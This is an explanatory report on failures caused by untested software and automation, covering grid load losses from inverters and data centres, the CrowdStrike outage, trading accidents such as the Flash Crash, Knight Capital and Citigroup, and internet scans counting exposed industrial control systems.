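A solar farm feeds its power into the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Software in each inverter monitors the grid's voltage and frequency and disconnects the inverter if either seems dangerous. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire, east of Los Angeles, caused a series of short circuits on transmission lines. The grid's protection cleared them quickly, as it should, but after one of them the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts (MW) of solar power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

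NERC's investigation traced most of this loss to how some inverters measured frequency. The American grid runs at 60 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. A short circuit briefly distorts the voltage wave. If the distortion delays the end of one cycle by one millisecond, the cycle seems to last 17.7 milliseconds, which corresponds to 56.6 cycles a second. Many inverters disconnected immediately at anything below 57, although the grid's frequency had hardly changed. The remedy was to make inverters measure for longer before acting. Other inverters stopped because the voltage was low. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, reports that it had similar trouble with wind and solar plants and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

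Data centres have since caused the opposite problem, a sudden loss of demand. Their controls switch to batteries and generators when the grid supply looks unsafe for the computers. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia, according to POWER Magazine. Automatic equipment kept reconnecting the line in case the fault had cleared, and each attempt made the voltage dip again. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, a summary of later regulatory action, lists six successive faults. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), describes the rule many data centres followed as "3 strikes you're out". Their controls tolerated one or two dips, but a third within a minute made them switch the data centre to backup power, where it stayed until someone reconnected it to the grid.

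About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared almost at once, which the American Public Power Association says grid operators had not anticipated. With too little demand, frequency and voltage rise, and operators have to reduce generation and lower the voltage. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warned that large amounts of demand could disappear like this even when the grid's protection cleared a fault normally.

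About the same amount of data-centre load disconnected again in February 2025, and on 22 July 2026 Virginia lost about 3,800 MW. According to PJM's preliminary findings, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected first, after a line failed. This raised the voltage so much that a second group of data centres disconnected. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault of this kind, and that their settings were too sensitive.

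For the data centres, nothing had gone wrong, since their computers kept running. A data centre can test its backup system by cutting its own supply, and the test will pass. Nobody had tested what happens when many data centres respond to the same dip, so I would call this an untested interaction. Engineers could have named it after Blue Cut, but testing it would have been harder, because nobody wants to cause a short circuit on a live grid, and a realistic simulation needs the protection settings of sites owned by many different companies.

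Mandatory standards have been slow to arrive. NERC's rules did not apply to computing loads, so it first had to create a category for them. On 1 April 2026 it proposed to cover sites of 20 MW or more, connected at 60 kilovolts, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator, ordered NERC to file one or more standards by the end of the year and a plan for more by March 2027. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*, a presentation for the Texas grid operator, calls these the first standards for connecting such loads.

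By October the thresholds had risen to 50 MW and 100 kV. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the draft still needed approval from NERC's board and from federal regulators. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. At the beginning of December 2026, NERC's standard was still a proposal. Its first phase leaves out ride-through, the requirement to stay connected during a brief disturbance, which the data centres failed to do in 2024 and 2026. PJM expects NERC to add that requirement in 2027.

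### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called a sensor, which in 2024 ran on computers at many airlines, hospitals and banks. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike (2024), new versions of the sensor went through automated and manual testing, then a staged release that began on the company's own computers. Between versions, the company sent out data files that the sensor used to recognise new kinds of attack. It checked these files with a program and then released them to all customers at once.

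In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but its sensor code supplied only 20 values to compare against them. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first rules put a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that these earlier updates performed as expected. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value in field 21. The sensor tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20, reached into memory outside the list and crashed Windows. The program that checked the file before release had passed it because that program was written for 21 values.

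Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed each time they started, and someone had to repair them by hand. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

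This change was effectively untested, since loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would have shown the crash. The Hacker News (2024) reported that CrowdStrike attributed the outage to a "confluence" of shortcomings, of which the mismatched field count was the most prominent. The lack of a staged release seems just as important to me, because it determined how many computers a defective file could reach. Releasing the file to 1% of customers first would have limited the damage even if nobody had anticipated the defect. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for these updates and promised test cases that "better reflect production usage", according to The Stack's *CrowdStrike RCA leaves a lacuna*.

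CrowdStrike and DSC made similar mistakes 33 years apart. Each had a thorough procedure for major releases and a shortcut for changes that seemed too minor or routine to need it. Months of successful updates probably made CrowdStrike's shortcut look safer than it was.

### Why investigations cannot give a failure rate

GAO reported that after the telephone outages, nobody, including the FCC, knew how often major failures occurred or how extensive they were. To find out for 1990 and 1991, GAO had to contact the three largest long-distance carriers and 15 companies that controlled over 93% of local lines. In September 1991, the FCC had proposed requiring telephone companies to report failures (Los Angeles Times, *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*).

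Even a complete list of outages would omit untested changes that did no harm. DSC may have sent out dozens of small patches without incident before 1991. The NTSB worried that other pipeline operators might also be editing live SCADA databases, but it did not estimate how many did so or how often the edits caused no harm.

The explanations vary in quality. The NTSB had no stake in Olympic's reputation, though the controller declined to speak to it because of a criminal investigation. CrowdStrike and DSC were explaining their own mistakes to customers and to Congress, and had an interest in making the fault sound small and easy to correct. The technical details are probably right, since engineers elsewhere could check many of them, but it is harder to know how often these companies had taken the same shortcut before.

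Recent load losses on the grid come closest to providing a failure rate, because operators record them even when they cause no blackout. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that NERC examined 26 such events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that cryptocurrency mines could drop between 17% and 95% of their consumption within milliseconds of a fault. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the faults that the same mines got through without dropping load.

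## Accident investigations in automated trading

Exchanges record the time of every order and trade, often to the millisecond, so investigators can reconstruct a trading accident in more detail than a pipeline rupture. But they usually can't read the trading programs, which firms keep secret unless a regulator compels them to explain. Accounts of single firms' mistakes are therefore fairly certain, while economists still disagree about crashes that involved the whole market.

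### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The data centres in Virginia each followed a sensible rule, but it caused trouble when many of them applied it to the same dip in voltage. Something similar happened in the stock market in October 1987. Pension funds and other large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy for limiting losses. As share prices fell, a computer model calculated how many stock index futures (contracts whose value follows the whole market) a fund should sell, and as prices rose, how many to buy back. One fund could do this without affecting prices much, but when many did it together, their sales lowered prices, and the models then calculated that the funds should sell more.

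Nicholas Brady, a banker, led the presidential task force that investigated the 1987 stock market crash. It estimated that $60 billion to $90 billion of shares were covered by portfolio insurance, a strategy that used computer models to calculate how much to sell as prices fell. Prices dropped in the three days before the weekend of 17 October. By then the models had called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. The computers only produced recommendations, and people still telephoned the orders to the trading floor, which slowed the selling and left a backlog for Monday. On Monday 19 October the funds sold about $4 billion more in futures, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%.

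The economist Richard Roll later pointed out that prices fell by more than 20% that month in 19 of 23 national markets, although few of those countries had much portfolio insurance. Portfolio insurance models probably worsened a fall that had other causes. Brady's task force recommended circuit breakers, and from 1988 US exchanges halted all trading if the Dow fell far enough.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

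By 2010, programs also sent the orders. On the afternoon of 6 May, with prices already falling, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed set out to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the description of the selling program in the joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Starting at 2:32 p.m., the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

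According to the joint report, the company had made a sale of this size once in the preceding year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that did take account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. In May, selling all 75,000 took about 20 minutes.

Traders often tie their sales to volume, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

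A simplified example shows how this could speed up the selling. Suppose other investors trade a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, so that the program begins by selling 900. Each contract it sells then changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. The program's sales follow this rule:

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + m × this minute's sales)

| Minute | Contracts sold if m = 5 | Contracts sold if m = 20 |
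|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,520 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 5,436 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 10,685 |

Each contract sold adds 0.09 × m contracts to the next minute's sales. If m is below about 11, each sale adds less than one contract, and sales settle at a steady rate (1,636 a minute when m is 5). If m is higher, sales keep growing, and when m is 20 the program would sell all 75,000 contracts within six minutes. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before trading paused, an average of 2,700 a minute, so the actual feedback was weaker than in the right-hand column.

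Neither the formula nor the program took price into account. High-frequency traders could resell the contracts, but someone eventually had to hold them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries who bought and sold within the day together never held more than 6,000 contracts at once. The rest had to go to investors who wanted a lower price. By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An instruction to stop selling after a fall of, say, 2% would have broken the loop for any value of m.

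The market-wide circuit breaker didn't trigger because the Dow fell by slightly less than the first threshold of 10%. A smaller safeguard at the futures exchange did pause trading, after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange. The exchange's computer checks whether stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, are about to trigger one another and move the price by more than 6 points. If so, it suspends trades for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and then restarts trading with an auction. After the pause, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes. Like the float switch on the water tank, this safeguard worked without anyone having to identify which program was at fault.

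Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes.

### The dispute over the cause

CME objected to the focus on one seller, saying that the program's orders were legitimate and made up less than 9% of trading while they ran. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported an early finding that one firm had sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51. If that was Waddell & Reed, its program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts after the pause, while the price was rising. So the program was hardly enough to cause a crash without an unusual shortage of buyers. The data company Nanex went further and argued that the seller never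 sent orders that would execute immediately. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, two economists who obtained the seller's trading data, found that about half of its orders would.

The public mainly suspected high-frequency traders of causing the crash. In a version of their paper revised in 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". Their programs habitually bought or sold the last few contracts available at a price just before it moved. This made little difference on a calm day, but on 6 May it hastened the fall. The published paper reports more neutrally that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash. A firm that had tested its program thoroughly on ordinary days would have seen the same behaviour and found nothing wrong with it. Outsiders will struggle to investigate further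 because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after the first results appeared.

Menkveld and Yueshen's own explanation, in *The Flash Crash*, is that arbitrage between two markets broke down shortly before the crash. Arbitrageurs normally buy E-mini futures when they are cheaper than SPY, a fund that holds the same shares, and sell SPY, which spreads a large sale over both markets. When this stopped working, the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone. In *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a summary for the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, Yueshen estimates that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The paper calls the evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen writes that the true cause remains unknown.

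In 2015 US authorities named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false impression of supply or demand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market that day and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and on the days they studied, imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They broadly agreed with the joint report. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea does not show that the spoofing caused the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

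Aldrich and colleagues also doubted that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in SPY had been arriving later and later since the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label them as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they didn't trust the data, then returned once they could see that the reports were late. This explanation was preliminary, but it makes the recovery weaker evidence that trading pauses work.

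The selling program's operators could have tested it in 2010 by running it in a simulated market with rising volume and falling prices, and the 1987 crash was a good reason to consider doing so. They had no way to test it against other traders' programs, because the owners kept those secret. The nearest substitute is a simulated market that includes other trading programs, and researchers have since added AI traders to such simulations.

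### Knight Capital

The SEC adopted its market access rule six months after the Flash Crash, and brokers had to comply fully by 30 November 2011. Eight months after that deadline, Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning.

The fault in Knight's order router predated the rule. The router had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped the trading once the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) could still start it. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was full. According to the SEC, Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

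In July 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had started Power Peg. Over several days from 27 July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check. An order with the flag set to "yes" would join the exchange's programme on seven servers and start Power Peg on the eighth. Installing new code in stages is usually sensible, but it could reveal little here because the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August.

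At 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The eighth server then received 212 customer orders. It kept sending smaller orders for each one, even though another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 for each original order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

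Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Going back to the previous version is a normal response to a bad update, but the previous version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the fault spread to all eight servers.

Senior staff could see that something was wrong. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million position limit, and they eventually grew to more than 3,000 times that limit. But the risk monitor, a program called PMON, only displayed positions after the trades had happened. It was not connected to the router, so it could not block orders. It also gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them, and its figures were late when trading was heavy. The account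 held positions from several sources, which made the unwanted shares harder to trace. A cap on order prices didn't apply because Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened. Yet Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, since one of its trading groups had one that stopped certain strategies when losses passed a limit.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. The test used made-up data, and on Monday morning one desk's computers were still using that data to quote prices. Knight restricted the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a line to the checklist for the next test. According to the SEC, it did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. Knight's compliance reviews had the same weakness. They mostly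 listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* calls the missing retest in 2005 the biggest failure and the missed server perhaps the least serious, and notes that the worst mistakes predated the rule. It also disputes the charge that the router needed checks of its own, since code deep inside a system doesn't normally repeat checks made earlier, just as it doesn't ask for a password twice. This comparison seems weak for a router, whose purpose is to turn one order into many. Knight's earlier checks dealt with 212 orders, and the millions came into existence after them. (The engineer John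 Allspaw has criticised the SEC's order on different grounds, for judging Knight with hindsight.)

Knight is the trading accident that most clearly supports the claim about skipped tests. Retesting old code after moving part of it was standard practice in 2005, and sending Power Peg a single order in a test environment would have shown that it didn't stop.

### What the rules would have caught

Four sets of rules now cover most of what went wrong in 2010 and 2012.

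| Rule | In force from | Who has to comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule (15c3-5) | 2011 | US brokers | Automatic blocks on erroneous or excessive orders |
| Limit up-limit down | 2013 | US exchanges and other trading venues | No trades outside a moving price band |
| Regulation SCI | 2015 | US exchanges, clearing houses and some large private venues | Tested, resilient systems and reports of failures |
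| RTS 6 | 2018 | EU firms that trade by algorithm | Separate test environment, limited release, emergency stop |

The market access rule was in force when Knight failed, and obeying it would have prevented most of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop linked to the account's $2 million limit would have acted within about a second. Knight had no such stop, but its chief executive had signed a compliance certificate in March 2012. Because of a drafting error that nobody noticed, the certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

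Limit up-limit down deals with absurd prices like Accenture's. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the past five minutes. Shares that have averaged $40, for example, must stay between $38 and $42, and if the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands would have limited some of the price jumps that Knight caused, but the router could have kept buying within them. Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, which made it hard to value funds that held many of them.

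Regulation SCI is the American rule most concerned with testing, but it would not have applied to Knight's router because it does not cover ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, comes closest to requiring the tests that Knight skipped. Firms have to test algorithms and substantial updates away from the live market before using them, and then release them with limits on the size and number of orders. They must be able to cancel all their orders at once, and their monitoring has to raise alerts within five seconds. Moving a counter probably would not have counted as a substantial update to a function nobody used, but the alerts and the emergency stop would have helped. The UK kept the standard when it left the EU, and it applied to Citigroup's London broker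 in May 2022.

### Citigroup's basket of shares

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the British market regulator's account of the case, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order became one for a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

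The trader checked one field for the total. It should have multiplied the quantity by the previous day's index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the default price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was what the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. The missing feed also weakened a warning about the size of the whole basket, which showed only that the value could not be found.

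A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. The other 65 were hard blocks, which stopped $248 billion of the orders. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Citigroup's trading algorithm rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces, which was meant to take all day. Its automatic controls suspended most of the orders as they ran. The trader noticed a strange position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries, one European index had briefly dropped by 4%, and Citigroup had lost $48 million.

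This was a better result than Knight's. Only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket reached the market as completed trades, partly because several automatic limits worked and partly because the algorithm was slow by design. One missing limit and one loosened limit explain much of the damage. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but nobody had installed it in London. Another control suspended sales of a stock after its price moved 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it for the next two years.

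Human monitoring added little protection. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and six minutes before the mistake it had passed the task to a desk that mostly served outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders but did not pass them on, as its staff were busy telephoning colleagues to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it should have shown. That team e-mailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

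The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), described the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Those rules already required firms to test their systems fully. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Citigroup could easily have specified a test that sent an absurdly large basket from the trader's screen to a simulated exchange. That test would probably have exposed the missing limit, but perhaps not the false total, which appeared only when the price feed was down.

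Citigroup had warnings too. In May 2018 a client asked it to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the two orders should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both as too large. The monitoring desk split the purchase into two parts and sent the first, but did not see the rejected sale until the market had closed. Citigroup bought two million shares without the offsetting sale and lost $2.7 million. It added a check for the exchanges' size limits and planned to rank alerts by importance. A month later, internal auditors tested 19 controls on the kind of trading desk involved in 2022. They judged four badly designed but found all 19 to be operating effectively. An audit of existing controls could easily miss a block that London didn't have until 13 May 2022, when Citigroup installed one with a limit of $4 billion.

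## Internet scans and attacks on exposed control systems

Accident reports leave out software that never failed. Internet scans fill part of this gap by counting control devices that anyone online can reach, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The latest count is about 134,000. The programs on these devices are probably the largest group running in an environment they weren't tested in, since so much control equipment dates from a time when only people inside the plant could connect to it. But the total depends heavily on the counting method, and known attacks have reached only a small fraction of the devices.

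### What a scanner can see

Every machine directly on the internet has a numerical address. The most common address system allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try them all. Each address has 65,536 numbered ports, which work like extensions on an office telephone line, and most protocols have a usual port. The simplest scan only checks which ports are open, so it greatly overcounts industrial systems. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) searched for the usual ports of 17 industrial protocols and found about 23 times as many addresses as were actually using one of those protocols. The others ran unrelated software on the same port numbers or were decoys that accepted any connection.

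A better scan uses the industrial protocol itself. If the town's PLC has ended up online, for example, the scanner can send it a Modbus request for its identity. Modbus has no passwords, so the PLC replies with its maker and model, and the scanner stores the reply. Censys, an American company, does this continually on every port. Its older rival Shodan covers fewer ports and rescans them less often. Both run public search engines, so attackers can use the results too.

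A device's reply to a scan rarely shows what the device is for, because the same model of PLC can fill a town's water tank or run an ornamental fountain. In *Distinguishing Internet-Facing ICS Devices Using PLC Programming Information*, a thesis at the US Air Force's university, Williams (2014) looked for clues in the controllers' programming. Operator screens often reveal more. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reports that, of the screens Censys found through one manufacturer's protocol, it linked 34% to water systems and 23% to agriculture.

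Scans also miss devices on private networks and on networks whose operators have asked not to be scanned. They may miss old equipment too, if it doesn't support the scanner's protocol. *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) found 41 American controllers of an older type, 34 of which were missing from the usual count for that manufacturer.

### Counts from 2011 to 2024

Engineers long assumed that most industrial systems were separated from outside networks by an "air gap". Shodan, which started in 2009, made it possible to check. *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces* (Leverett, 2011), a Cambridge master's thesis, was an early attempt to measure the exposure. A year later, the conference talk *The last gasp of the industrial air gap* (Leverett, 2012) presented more than 12,000 industrial control systems as counterexamples, and another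 22,000 systems that ran heating, ventilation and other building services. Leverett also worked with ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for control systems, to warn the owners. According to InfoconDB's *the last gasp of the industrial air gap*, the project contacted 63 countries.

In 2012 two American researchers, Bob Radvanovsky and Jake Brodsky, began collecting data for a larger count called Project SHINE. Many people had told them to expect "very few, if any" devices, according to Tofino Security's *Project SHINE*. They found over a million addresses, and typically added 2,000 to 8,000 more each day. Their count included related software as well as devices. Dark Reading's *Thousands Of Industrial Control Systems At Risk* reports that they cut a list of about 500,000 addresses, with ICS-CERT's help, to about 7,200 in the United States that were "directly related to control systems".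 The longer list may have covered other countries too, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overcount. Many of the 7,200 had weak or default passwords, or none.

Counts of exposed control systems can include systems that are not critical infrastructure. Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014) used data up to January 2014. According to SecurityWeek, the systems it covered included water utilities, several electrical substations, mining equipment, wind farms and a crematorium. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) found about 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only about 18,000 after excluding building controls.

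Ten years after Project SHINE, the scanning services still produced different results. Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three of them in April 2024, the same month Mladenov and colleagues took their main sample of Censys data.

| Data, April 2024 | What the count included | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver | Devices it classed as industrial | 61,700 |
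| Censys | Addresses using one of six common industrial protocols | 106,200 |
| Shodan | Devices it tagged as industrial | 111,100 |
| Censys, analysed by Mladenov and colleagues | Addresses using one of 17 protocols, without suspected decoys | 119,500 |
| Censys, analysed by Mladenov and colleagues | The same 17 protocols, with suspected decoys | 139,900 |
| Censys | Everything it labelled industrial | 237,200 |

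Censys's widest definition included devices that used none of the common industrial protocols. Shadowserver's total was low mostly because it found only about 6,300 Modbus devices, while Shodan found 33,000 and Censys nearly 55,000. Trends within one service are somewhat more informative. Kopriva found that the Shodan and Censys counts had each risen by about 30,000 since May 2021, although better scanning could account for some of the increase.

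Later in 2024 Censys published a count of 145,000 exposed services, which SecurityWeek reported as "systems". One host, meaning a machine at an address, can offer several services. If the town's PLC answers in both Modbus and a second protocol, it counts as two services but one host. When Censys later counted hosts, its figure for 2024 was about 129,000. Comparing the 145,000 services with the 134,000 hosts of 2026 would suggest that exposure had fallen, although Censys's count of hosts rose.

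The loosest definitions produce far higher counts. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) reports nearly 20 million "OT-related devices" on the public internet, about 150 times the Censys figure.

### Decoys, modems and double counting

Security researchers set up decoys, known as honeypots, that imitate a control device and record what attackers do. Mladenov and colleagues looked for honeypots in three ways. They checked for responses that identify some decoy software, such as a serial number that no real device has. They suspected devices that seemed to be in rented data centres, because few real controllers are there. They also suspected devices with many open ports. A real controller usually has a handful, while one decoy that the researchers installed themselves had 64,527.

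By these criteria, about 15% of the apparent control devices were decoys in April 2024, and about 25% in January 2025. A third of the suspected decoys in the April 2024 sample were low-confidence cases. The share of decoys varied by protocol and reached 92% for one that few real devices use.

The researchers' checks mostly supported their method. It caught both decoys they had set up, and a Dutch research network confirmed four more. One of the largest energy companies in Northern Europe confirmed that a device they had classed as real was its own and was online by accident. But the method would mistake a decoy with one open port on an ordinary company's network for a real device. In SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*, a Censys researcher called the approach "very reasonable and defensible", though it found more decoys than Censys usually does. John Matherly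 of Shodan said his service now removes industrial decoys automatically, which partly explains its lower totals.

If 15% to 25% of the 134,000 were decoys, there would be 100,000 to 114,000 real devices. That range is probably too low, because in August 2026 Censys had already excluded some hosts that were probably not real control devices. Its July figure was 138,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

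Several real hosts may belong to a single installation. Cheek, of the security company Flare, examined a sample of 434 American hosts that identified themselves as Rockwell Automation equipment. Many had neighbouring addresses and offered identical services, which suggests several devices at one site. One such group had 19 hosts. Counting each group as one installation reduced the 434 hosts to 285 installations. At that ratio, the 2,945 Rockwell hosts that Censys had counted in the United States might be about 1,900 installations. This estimate is uncertain because the sample was not random and a phone company can also give neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers.

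More than a third of the Rockwell hosts worldwide were cellular modems, which connect equipment through the mobile phone network. These modems pass messages to a controller behind them, so an owner who follows advice to secure the controller may still leave the modem open.

Devices also appear and disappear between scans. Mladenov and colleagues found that almost a third of the real devices they saw in January 2024 were missing in April, while a larger number of new ones had appeared. They thought most were the same devices with new addresses. Cheek tested this explanation on Rockwell equipment using serial numbers and found that only 28 of 2,623 devices had changed address within a month. About half were unreachable some of the time. Cheek's evidence is more direct, but it covers one make in one country. If the same pattern holds more widely, a utility that checks once and finds nothing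 may have checked while the connection was down.

### The 2026 count and the missing owners

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts in early 2026, some 4% more than in 2024. The increase is smaller than the uncertainty about decoys, so it is hard to distinguish from no change. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) also describes the count as flat. Bitsight runs its own scans, which found an average of about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026).

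Although the total stayed flat, Europe's share fell from 36.5% to 32%, with France, Italy and Belgium accounting for about 85% of the decline. Europe's count fell from roughly 47,000 hosts to 43,000, while the count for the rest of the world rose from 82,000 to 91,000. Censys mentions new European cybersecurity rules as a possible reason but does not claim that they caused the fall. The United States has over 40,000 exposed hosts, about as many as Europe.

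About 70% of exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, and this share has hardly changed in two and a half years. A remote well or pumping station may have no cable connection, so somebody installs a cellular modem, whose address belongs to the phone company. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Verizon's mobile network carries 10% of all exposed hosts and 27.5% of exposed operator screens. A researcher who finds a pump on that network and looks up the owner of the address will find Verizon, which has no authority over the pump's settings and may not pass on a warning.

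Warnings don't always work even when researchers know whom to contact. Mladenov and colleagues wrote to four German industrial plants about their controllers. None had replied after 90 days, and the controllers were still online. When a Dutch internet provider was told about 246 exposed devices on its network, it said it would consider informing its customers.

### Davis-Besse and Aliquippa

In the best-known early incident, the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in January 2003. The worm copied itself between computers running Microsoft's database software. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, whose alarms failed during the blackout that August. The plant's firewall would have stopped the worm, but a contractor's line into the company network bypassed it. An internet scan would probably have missed that line. According to GAO's 2004 report, the worm disabled a safety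 monitoring system for nearly five hours, and the plant's process computer was unavailable for about six.

The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and the operators still had analog instruments. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. Installing it would have stopped this worm, but a complete list of connections into the plant would have helped against other worms too.

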